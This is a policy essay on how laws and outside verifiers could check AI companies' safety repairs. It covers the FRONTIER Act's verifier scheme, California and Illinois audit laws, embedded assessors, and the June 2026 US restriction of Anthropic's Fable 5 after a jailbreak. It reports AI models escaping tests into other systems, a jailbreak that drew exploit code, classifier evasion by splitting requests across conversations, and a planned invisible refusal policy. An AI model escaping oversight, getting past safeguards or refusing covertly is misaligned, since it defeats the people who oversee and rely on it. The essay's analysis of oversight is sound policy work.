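A check on repairs delays the company whose model failed, while its American competitors can keep selling. This doesn't give them the advantage that opponents describe, because the same law binds them and they will also have to wait if their own safeguards fail. Companies with fewer failures gain, but so, less desirably, do companies that don't look for failures.

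The rivals that opponents usually have in mind are Chinese developers, who also face regulation. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model, for example by retraining, and report to the authorities. This is a duty to fix failures, though it concerns forbidden content far more than hacking or biological weapons. The measures exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they do little to restrain internal research or models released abroad.

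Western rules apply to some of this activity. The EU's AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A government can also bar a foreign company from selling access to a model. But it can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded copies, which they can run themselves. The best open-weight models now come from China, and a rule that works by shutting down a company's service wouldn't stop people from running them.

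Some developers could fall outside the laws' definitions. Kaplan writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year from now. A foreign or smaller company could then match today's leading models while staying well below the threshold. SB 53 is less vulnerable because it covers any developer that has trained even one model above the threshold.

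So some rivals would escape the requirement, but the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. A two-week halt to all research would use up about 8% of a six-month lead, or about 15% of a three-month lead. A single check would not erase the lead in either case, although a series of them could. Delaying a release may also slow some followers, because they can't train their own models on a stronger model's answers until they have access to it.

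### Whether lost weeks compound

AI companies increasingly use AI to do their research, so a company with a better model may also improve faster. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its own systems in May 2026. In March, it polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its best model as without AI. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower. People still chose most of the problems, and the company found that the models were still much weaker at setting goals than at carrying out experiments.

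If a company stops all research for two weeks and then continues exactly as before, it reaches every later milestone two weeks late, whether progress is steady or accelerating. But when progress speeds up, the pause makes a bigger difference to what its models can do on any given day. A two-week lag means an 8% difference in the length of task they can complete if that length doubles every four months, and a 38% difference if it doubles every month.

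The delay can grow if the company loses customers and has less money for chips and staff. It can shrink if the company learns from discoveries that others publish during the pause, or uses the time to plan better experiments. A company that continues its research with an old model instead of a new one loses less than the full two weeks, though how much less depends on how much the new model speeds up the work.

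Outsiders have little evidence on that last point. METR spent time inside Anthropic in October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both organisations were very uncertain how to read it. The claim that weeks compound is plausible, but a legislator cannot yet put a reliable number on it. The same possibility also supports caution, because research that speeds itself up would leave less time to correct a failed safeguard.

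### Whether losing the lead makes the world less safe

The cost of delay depends on who takes the lead. Anthropic fears that if careful companies stop alone, the "least cautious" ones will catch up. OpenAI's rules give this fear some support. According to Fortune (2025), the company reserved the right that year to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A leader that is losing ground may lower its standards, so one reckless rival could make several companies less safe.

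National security adds to the concern, because a government that depends on having better cyber tools than its adversaries has reason to dislike any rule that slows its own companies. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, describe the most capable systems as increasingly vital to countries' security. But a government can use a model without a public release. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter cites a *Financial Times* report that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to conduct cyberattacks when the public could not buy it. The US government also ordered restrictions on Fable 5, despite the commercial advantage the model gave an American company.

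The leading companies' record weakens this premise. OpenAI and Anthropic both had models break out of tests and into other people's systems in 2026, so a lead by either company doesn't guarantee safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Anthropic decide how fast the industry should move while the company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. His objection doesn't depend on Anthropic being insincere, because a company with that much at stake is a poor judge of whether its own lead is good for everyone.

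Also, a lead improves safety only if the company uses some of that time for safety work. Suppose a careful company is six months ahead of a careless one. It can take two weeks to make sure a safeguard works and remain more than five months ahead. If it never uses any of the time for fear of shrinking its lead, its customers get a better model sooner, but the model gets no extra checking. The argument that delay hands the lead to rivals is strongest when the gap is only a few weeks, the rival is plainly less careful and the rule can't be applied to that rival. It is much weaker when the closest competitors are companies in the same country under the same law.

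### A rule that binds every leading company

Competition can also be the reason to make checks mandatory. Suppose two companies each expect to repair a serious fault this year. A proper outside check would save each company $60 million in expected losses from a bad repair and cost it $20 million in sales that customers postpone. If only one company waits for the check, it also loses $70 million in business to its competitor.

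| | The rival waits | The rival doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|
| The company waits | Gains $40 million | Loses $30 million |
| The company doesn't wait | Gains $70 million | Gains nothing |

Each company earns more by not waiting, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip the check and gain nothing, although each would be $40 million better off if both waited. A law that requires both to wait gives them a result that neither could reach alone. It also protects outsiders, whose losses don't appear in the table.

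If customers took away less than $40 million of business, each company would choose the check without a law. Long contracts, habit and a good older model make customers less likely to switch. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It also had a reason to stress the cost, because it was arguing for rules that would bind its rivals.

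Delay doesn't always lower a company's share price. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve the next one, and that it had delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have expected the proposed law to slow Anthropic's competitors as well.

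A common rule has drawbacks the table leaves out. It removes the penalty only among the companies it covers, so a foreign rival could still take the $70 million from both. It can also impose one schedule on very different repairs. And if the leading companies help write it, they may choose requirements that they already meet but smaller competitors can't afford.

### The case for slowing down on purpose

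Some people want the most advanced AI to develop more slowly so that safety research, law and institutions can catch up. They see delay as a benefit, so for them the decision rule needs another term. If each day of delay is worth *B* to society because it gives others time to prepare, the net loss from waiting is (*V* − *B*) × *T*. When *B* is larger than *V*, a check is worthwhile even if it catches nothing.

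Anthropic moved towards this position on 4 June 2026. *When AI builds itself* describes how AI systems could come to design and build their own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. The company thought this could happen before most institutions were ready and might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. It wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, but it did not offer to stop alone. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports the company's warning that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead.

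The Internet Governance Project (IGP, 2026) disputed the appeal's premise, citing its own research challenging the idea that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful, autonomous system. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported doubts that AI was as close to improving itself as the company suggested. Anthropic had acknowledged that progress might stall for lack of better research judgement, chips or electricity, but considered that unlikely. If progress does stall, a pause would sacrifice useful products to prevent something that would not have happened anyway.

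Others questioned Anthropic's motive for calling for a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed confidentially for a share offering, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, days before it published the appeal. The following week, Anthropic released Fable 5 with limits on helping users develop frontier language models. The company attributed the limits to its concern about accelerated development, while critics suspected that it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic had first planned to make these refusals invisible to users, but reversed that decision after protests. These events are a good reason to let someone other than the companies decide whether to slow down, though they don't refute the case for doing so.

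Slowing down also harms people. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He still concluded in September that companies had to slow the growth of their models' abilities, because progress had been very fast since the summer and work on the risks needed time to keep up. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf. At a staff meeting that month, Altman had already discussed a voluntary pause by his company and its rivals, though Siddiqui noted that agreement might be difficult.

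By late November, both companies had more specific proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, set out five principles for legislation (Amodei, 2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* lists them as risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators with access like that of employees, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole (Mowshowitz, 2026). The legal speed limit would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. The company evidently thinks a longer wait would be right if everyone had to observe it.

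OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they understood their models' behaviour and had better tools for monitoring it (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity is measured after a model's initial training and does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much better at writing code or solving scientific problems.

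Checking that a fix works and deliberately slowing AI development require different rules. A slowdown has to affect training and internal use, where new abilities come from, and apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. A check on a fix begins with a known failure and should end as soon as the evidence is good enough. If legislators used such checks to slow the industry, they would delay companies that reported failures but not those that had found none. Examiners would also have no reason to finish quickly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* comes closer to combining the two aims, because it would require structured safety documentation before a company continued any frontier reinforcement learning run, and a company without good evidence would have to wait.

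Both kinds of rule need someone to judge the evidence. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman's proposal leaves open who would check that companies kept to the limits and what would happen to any that broke them. Until someone is responsible for checking, a company that waits has only its rivals' word that they are waiting too.

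## Outside verifiers with a legal duty to judge the fix

A government can check AI companies with its own staff, or it can license private organisations to do the work. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed the second approach in April 2023. Under their plan for "regulatory markets", the government would decide what regulation should achieve, and licensed private regulators would compete over how to achieve it. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, says this approach spares legislators from writing technical tests into a law that will soon be out of date, and lets the private verifiers recruit specialists from AI companies, insurers and safety institutes.

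Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the fullest legal design of this kind. The bill is still before the US House of Representatives, which sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Who the verifiers would be and what they would judge

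Each of the largest developers would choose its own licensed verifier (IVO) and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO would examine the models the company uses internally as well as those it sells, which matters because an unreleased model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan to a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. The plan would describe the applicant's tests, its experts' qualifications, and how it would prescribe corrective actions and check whether the developer had carried them out. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

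The IVO would judge whether the developer's measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, using SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage. An IVO's remit would therefore not have covered OpenAI's fix for GPT-4o's flattery, but it would probably have covered the escape of the company's agents in July 2026. Although nobody was hurt in the escape, an IVO judges the harm a weakness could cause as well as any harm it has already caused.

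The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first IVO with room for a client was licensed, developers would have a year to retain one. If that licence took six months to issue after the rules were written, developers could wait about two years after the bill became law before retaining an IVO.

### The calendar

The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. Each report would start a fixed series of steps, timed from the day the developer receives it.

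| Deadline | Step | Who receives the document |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The IVO reports any deficiencies and recommends corrective actions | The developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time |
| Day 14 | The developer describes what it has done or intends to do | The IVO |
| Seven days later | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate | The developer |
| Day 30 | The developer sends in a post-assessment report that includes the opinion | The Under Secretary |
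| Day 30 | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's original report | The public, with copies to federal and state officials |

A quicker procedure would apply when an earlier conclusion stops being true. The IVO would have seven days to send a supplemental report after determining that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, its recommended corrective actions would no longer be enough, or part of the developer's post-assessment report had become inaccurate. The developer would have seven days to respond, and the IVO would have seven more to give an opinion. Both documents would have to reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of the supplemental report.

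The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including to check whether the developer had carried out the recommended corrective actions. This power is the closest section 5 comes to a check on a finished repair, but the Under Secretary would not be required to use it.

### One deficiency, from report to repair

Suppose a developer uses a classifier to block requests for help with biological weapons. The IVO splits 200 dangerous requests across several conversations each, and the classifier misses 12 of them, or 6%. On 1 March the IVO reports this and recommends that the developer retrain the classifier to read a user's conversations together and add split requests to the tests it runs before every release.

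By 15 March the developer replies that it has added the tests and plans to retrain the classifier by the end of April. By 22 March the IVO signs an opinion that this plan is adequate, and the Under Secretary has the opinion by 31 March. Everyone has met their deadlines, but the classifier still misses 6% of split requests.

The developer finishes retraining on time. On 20 May the IVO tests the new classifier, finds that it misses eight requests out of 200, and concludes that its own March recommendations were not enough. It sends a supplemental report on 27 May. The developer replies by 3 June with a plan to retrain again, the IVO gives its opinion by 10 June, and the Under Secretary receives both by 17 June, 108 days after the first report. Customers have been using the model throughout.

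Without the May test, this process would be only an exchange of letters, and section 5 doesn't set a date for the test. The IVO's assessment is supposed to be "ongoing", so a diligent IVO would retest soon after the promised completion date, but a less diligent one could wait for its next regular report, due by 1 September. A careful IVO would also want a larger sample, because even 200 tests without a miss would only show, with 95% confidence, that the classifier misses fewer than about 1.5% of such requests.

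### Whether the developer has to carry out the fix

Section 5 requires the developer to retain an IVO, give it access, respond to its findings and publish its reports, but not to carry out the corrective actions. A developer that fails to meet any of these requirements could owe up to $1 million a day. In the example, sending the March response 30 days late could cost $30 million. A developer that replied on time that it intended to do nothing would probably owe nothing under section 5, although the IVO's opinion would presumably be damning.

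The duty to be truthful also has gaps. The bill penalises material misrepresentations and omissions in the report due on day 30, but the developer's own description of its repair goes to the IVO on day 14 and need not appear in that report. A government lawyer could argue that a false description breaks the duty to provide one, but the bill doesn't state this directly. Promises are even harder to enforce, because a company's statement of what it intends to do is false only if it didn't intend to do it at the time. If the developer later abandons its plan, the main consequence under section 5 is another report.

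The bill offers stronger tools elsewhere. Section 4 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, and a court can order them to. If the developer in the example wrote the new tests into its framework, it would have a legal duty to run them. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks and could perhaps require each one to include a deadline for correcting deficiencies an IVO finds. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase appears among the rules for IVOs, so it more likely refers to a verifier's failings than to a developer's.

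If the IVO finds that a deficiency poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order. These powers do not cover a serious deficiency whose risk is not imminent. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies close known gaps early, not "only once a catastrophe is imminent".

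There is a reasonable case for keeping an IVO's advice non-binding, since the IVO may be wrong, the developer may know a better repair, and Congress might hesitate to let a private organisation issue orders that the company cannot appeal. But the bill could meet those concerns and still require a repair by letting the developer choose between the recommended action and an alternative that the IVO accepts, with a completion date and a right of appeal to the Under Secretary.

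### What the public, officials and courts would see

The public would learn more about the fault than about the repair. The developer must publish the IVO's report, which describes the deficiency and the recommended corrective actions. It does not have to publish its own response, the IVO's opinion of that response or any supplemental report. In the example, readers would know by the end of March that the classifier missed split requests. They might not learn that the first retraining attempt had failed unless the IVO mentioned it in its next regular report.

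Journalists also could not obtain the missing documents through a federal freedom-of-information request, because section 5 exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials. Developers could also redact the published report to protect trade secrets, security and several other interests, but only as far as reasonably necessary. Federal or state officials who thought a redaction too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide.

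Officials would see far more. The Under Secretary would receive each IVO report at the same time as the developer. Both the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could demand the unredacted version and its supporting evidence. State attorneys general who signed up would receive the regular and supplemental reports.

The federal government or one of those states could go to court to collect a penalty or enforce a duty. Section 5 doesn't set out how a judge should weigh an IVO's findings when an injured person sues the developer. The exemption from freedom-of-information requests doesn't mention court orders, so a claimant could ask a judge to make the developer hand over the full report, which developers and IVOs would have to keep for at least five years.

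### What the states require

California Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, and neither requires a developer to undergo an audit. One of them, SB 813, states that developers need not hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit as a condition of doing business in California, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements". SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how auditors can gain and lose IVO status. Designated IVOs must report each year on their methods, funding and governance.

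The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write safety standards for audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law has no commission and focuses on choosing the auditors. A developer that hires a California IVO to examine a repair may get a competent opinion, but the law doesn't require the developer to respond to that opinion or send it to the state.

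The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The registry must be fully working by 1 January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Until then, customers may find it hard to tell a serious auditor from a firm that merely calls itself one.

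Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires yearly audits of major frontier developers and sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. But the audits aren't timed to follow failures, so if a company repairs a dangerous fault a week after one audit, almost a year may pass before the next. Virginia's legislature has told a state commission to study the licensing of AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027. The coalition has advised legislators on several of these measures and favours them.

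California may soon go much further. On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the Assure Act, which would place evaluators chosen by the state inside large frontier developers. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The bill would extend incident reporting to the kinds of escape seen that summer, with a deadline of 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

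AB 1 is only a proposal, but the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and California's Attorney General is a co-sponsor (Mowshowitz 2026, *RTFB*). Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill, assuming legislators will correct its technical faults.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What developers must do | What others must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Federal bill | Retain an IVO, give it access and respond to its findings | IVOs report at least every six months |
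| SB 813 | California law | Nothing | The state sets criteria for IVOs, which report each year |
| AB 1405 | California law | Nothing | AI auditors register with the state |
| SB 315 | Illinois law | Undergo an independent audit every year | Auditors examine the company independently |
| Assure Act (AB 1) | California bill | Assess risks, report incidents quickly and admit evaluators | The state assigns the evaluators |

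### Assessors already inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies have let in outside assessors without a law requiring it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

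OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

These assessors can speak to the public more directly than an IVO could under the FRONTIER Act, where the developer publishes the report. Anthropic's terms also improve on those for METR's review of its August risk report, which gave the company a veto. But redaction alone can remove a great deal, as it did from METR's October study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic. Under the federal bill, officials could read the redacted passages even if the public couldn't.

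Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its assessors, let them examine a particular repair or act on what they find.

Continuing access is still well suited to checking repairs, because an assessor who is already inside when a failure happens can follow the diagnosis, see which explanations the engineers rejected and begin testing before they finish. A new assessor would spend the first weeks arranging access and learning how the systems work. The Assure Act would keep this advantage while taking the choice of assessor away from the company.

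Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, calls for mandatory evaluation. Developers would have to engage a qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's latest risk report. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but otherwise "should generally not be restricted", and would comment on whether the company's redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered. This would make excessive redaction harder to hide. However, the evaluator would review a periodic risk report, which may not cover a fix made between reports.

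### When the company chooses and pays its examiner

An IVO that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to judge that developer leniently. The FRONTIER Act lets each developer choose its IVO, and section 5 doesn't limit the developer's ability to replace one that gives an unfavourable opinion. The bill expressly forbids developers to make an auditor's fee depend on the result, but only for the separate compliance audits in section 4. It leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to later rules. California's SB 813 explicitly bars any payment to an IVO that depends on what it concludes, though the IVO may accept reasonable market rates.

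Banning such fees doesn't stop verifiers from hoping to be hired again. King argues that competition will reward good work because no developer wants a slow, incompetent or expensive verifier. But a developer may not want a strict one either, and thorough testing is often slow and expensive. Competition could therefore lower standards as easily as raise them unless the government can recognise poor work.

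The bill addresses this mainly by threatening the IVO's licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if a model the IVO verified turns out to have inadequate protection. The IVO can avoid revocation by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrective actions, and that the developer failed to carry them out. This gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems in writing. The developer also has less opportunity to negotiate the wording because the Under Secretary receives the report at the same time, although section 5 doesn't stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft.

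Suppose an IVO has three clients, each paying $20 million a year. A severe report raises the chance of losing one client by 30 percentage points, which costs the IVO $6 million in expected yearly revenue. A lenient report risks the IVO's licence and therefore the full $60 million. The expected losses are equal when leniency raises the chance of losing the licence by ten percentage points. If the government would detect a weak assessment less often than that, the IVO earns more by being lenient.

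The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. The case also shows the limits of reputation as a safeguard, because Andersen had as much to lose as any firm in its profession and still approved the accounts. Its collapse came too late to protect Enron's investors.

When the state assigns evaluators, as in the Assure Act, they don't have to fear losing a client, because the company has no say in who evaluates it. But they depend on the state instead, and a government that wanted a company to succeed or fail could choose its evaluators accordingly. That risk seems smaller than the commercial one as long as the assignment criteria are public and the same evaluator doesn't stay with one company for years.

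### Whether there are enough assessors

Demand for assessors could easily exceed supply. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. METR, one of the few groups able to do the work, is already embedded at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a serious mistake in its methods could affect assessments of both companies.

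The FRONTIER Act would handle a shortage of IVOs awkwardly. Its one-year deadline starts running for every very large developer when the government licenses the first IVO that can take a client, even if that IVO can take only one. Section 5 gives the other developers no extension. It does let an IVO subcontract specialised work to other organisations while remaining responsible for the result, so a small IVO could bring in biologists to test one repair and network engineers to test another. The bill would also require GAO to report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

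The shortage of assessors may be manageable if the strictest duty applies only to the largest companies. If five developers each needed a team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, they would need about 30 resident assessors in total. Finding that many suitable people is difficult but plausible. Broader laws in many countries might require several hundred, which would take years of training. This is a good reason to begin with the few developers whose failures could do the most harm.

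IVOs may also struggle to find assessors who are both expert and independent. Many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and King hopes that such engineers will join IVOs. Some may own shares in a former employer or hope to return to it. The bill would require IVOs to audit their own staff and leaders for such ties and disclose their funding sources. But if the rules excluded everyone with industry experience, the remaining assessors might miss faults that an insider would recognise.

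### Immunity from lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, so someone who lost only property or money could not sue even if the IVO had acted wilfully. The claimant would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed its legal obligations and the government's rules could not be found to have committed it.

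Critics can fairly object that the immunity removes a reason for verifiers to be careful. Fathom praises the idea of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", but under this bill they would answer to the Under Secretary and hardly ever to the people harmed. Because the immunity covers only losses from a catastrophic risk, an IVO might also be easier to sue over a modest failure than over a disaster.

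The argument for immunity is that few organisations would otherwise take the work. The bill's definition of a catastrophe includes damage of more than $1 billion, far more than a small nonprofit or a new firm could pay. A $100 million claim would ruin an organisation with $60 million in revenue as surely as a $1 billion claim would, so the larger liability adds little deterrence, but it might make insurance impossible to buy. Immunity for ordinary mistakes therefore seems justified while the profession is new. Immunity for gross negligence, such as approving a repair without testing it, is harder to justify. Congress could allow those claims up to a fixed limit that insurers would cover.

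### What an approval would mean

People could easily misread a favourable opinion from an IVO. Under the bill's standard, it means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a risk that many people would find alarming. When the opinion concerns a repair, it may also refer to work that the developer has only promised to do. A company that used such an opinion to advertise its repair as "independently verified" would be exaggerating.

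Official approval can also change what happens in court. An early draft of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong incentive to seek certification, and to choose the most lenient certifier. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. It also requires the state to announce that its criteria for auditors are not an endorsement of any AI system.

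California's final wording handles this better. A jury should give some credit to a developer that invited a thorough check and acted on it, and a claimant should be able to show that the check was shallow or that the developer changed the model afterwards. To make this possible, the opinion has to include the model version, the test results and the parts of the repair still unfinished.

The withdrawal of an approval should also be as public as the approval itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that discovers an earlier favourable finding no longer holds must tell the government and the developer within a week, but nobody has to tell the public. The favourable report could stay on the developer's website for up to seven months, until the next regular report replaces it. A one-line notice that the IVO had withdrawn its finding would warn customers without revealing how to exploit the fault.

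## Government orders that restrict a model until it is repaired

An IVO can report that a repair has failed, but customers keep using the model while the developer tries again. A government can instead order the developer to withdraw the model until it fixes the problem. The United States first did this to a leading AI model in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days.

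### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. Anthropic had told the government about the launch in advance. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that officials did not object. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's stronger claim that it had explicit approval.

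Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking ability of every company's leading models. White House officials then asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the weakness. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (Wired, 2026) reports that the agency replied that it believed a user could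 strip away Fable 5's safeguards.

Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Washington time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat. A formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access, inside or outside the United States. It had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. Its older models stayed available.

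The order restricted access by nationality, which did little to address the fault because an American could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreigner. Anthropic withdrew the model entirely only because it could not check its users' nationality. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it may have denied access to some of the people best placed to repair the model.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

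Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. One difficulty was that officials had given different conditions for lifting the restriction. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one official said on the first night that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Anthropic could do nothing to meet that condition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wanted the restriction lifted once the company had patched the jailbreak. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

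On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), what evidence the department had relied on, whether it had given Anthropic that evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when the models could return. Security professionals also wrote to Lutnick, asking him to lift the controls and have the analysis behind them re-examined, according to Moussouris, who signed their letter.

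Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, allowing approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 returned first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could choose who used it. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day.

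### Whether Anthropic declined to act

In the administration's account, which Sacks gave on 13 June, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" when he refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Another source told Axios that the government would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing it. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue.

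Both accounts may be partly right. Anthropic kept the models online on Friday afternoon after officials had asked it to withdraw them. But it could hardly have retrained and tested a classifier in 90 minutes, so only a shutdown would have met the deadline. The company spent the 90 minutes arguing that the flaw was minor, and officials evidently took this as a refusal.

Anthropic's evidence that the flaw was minor is fairly good. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the demonstration that Fable 5 had written. Anthropic also says it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Someone can therefore get past some of the blocks without reaching anything dangerous, and Anthropic says this is what happened in Amazon's case. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security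 firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

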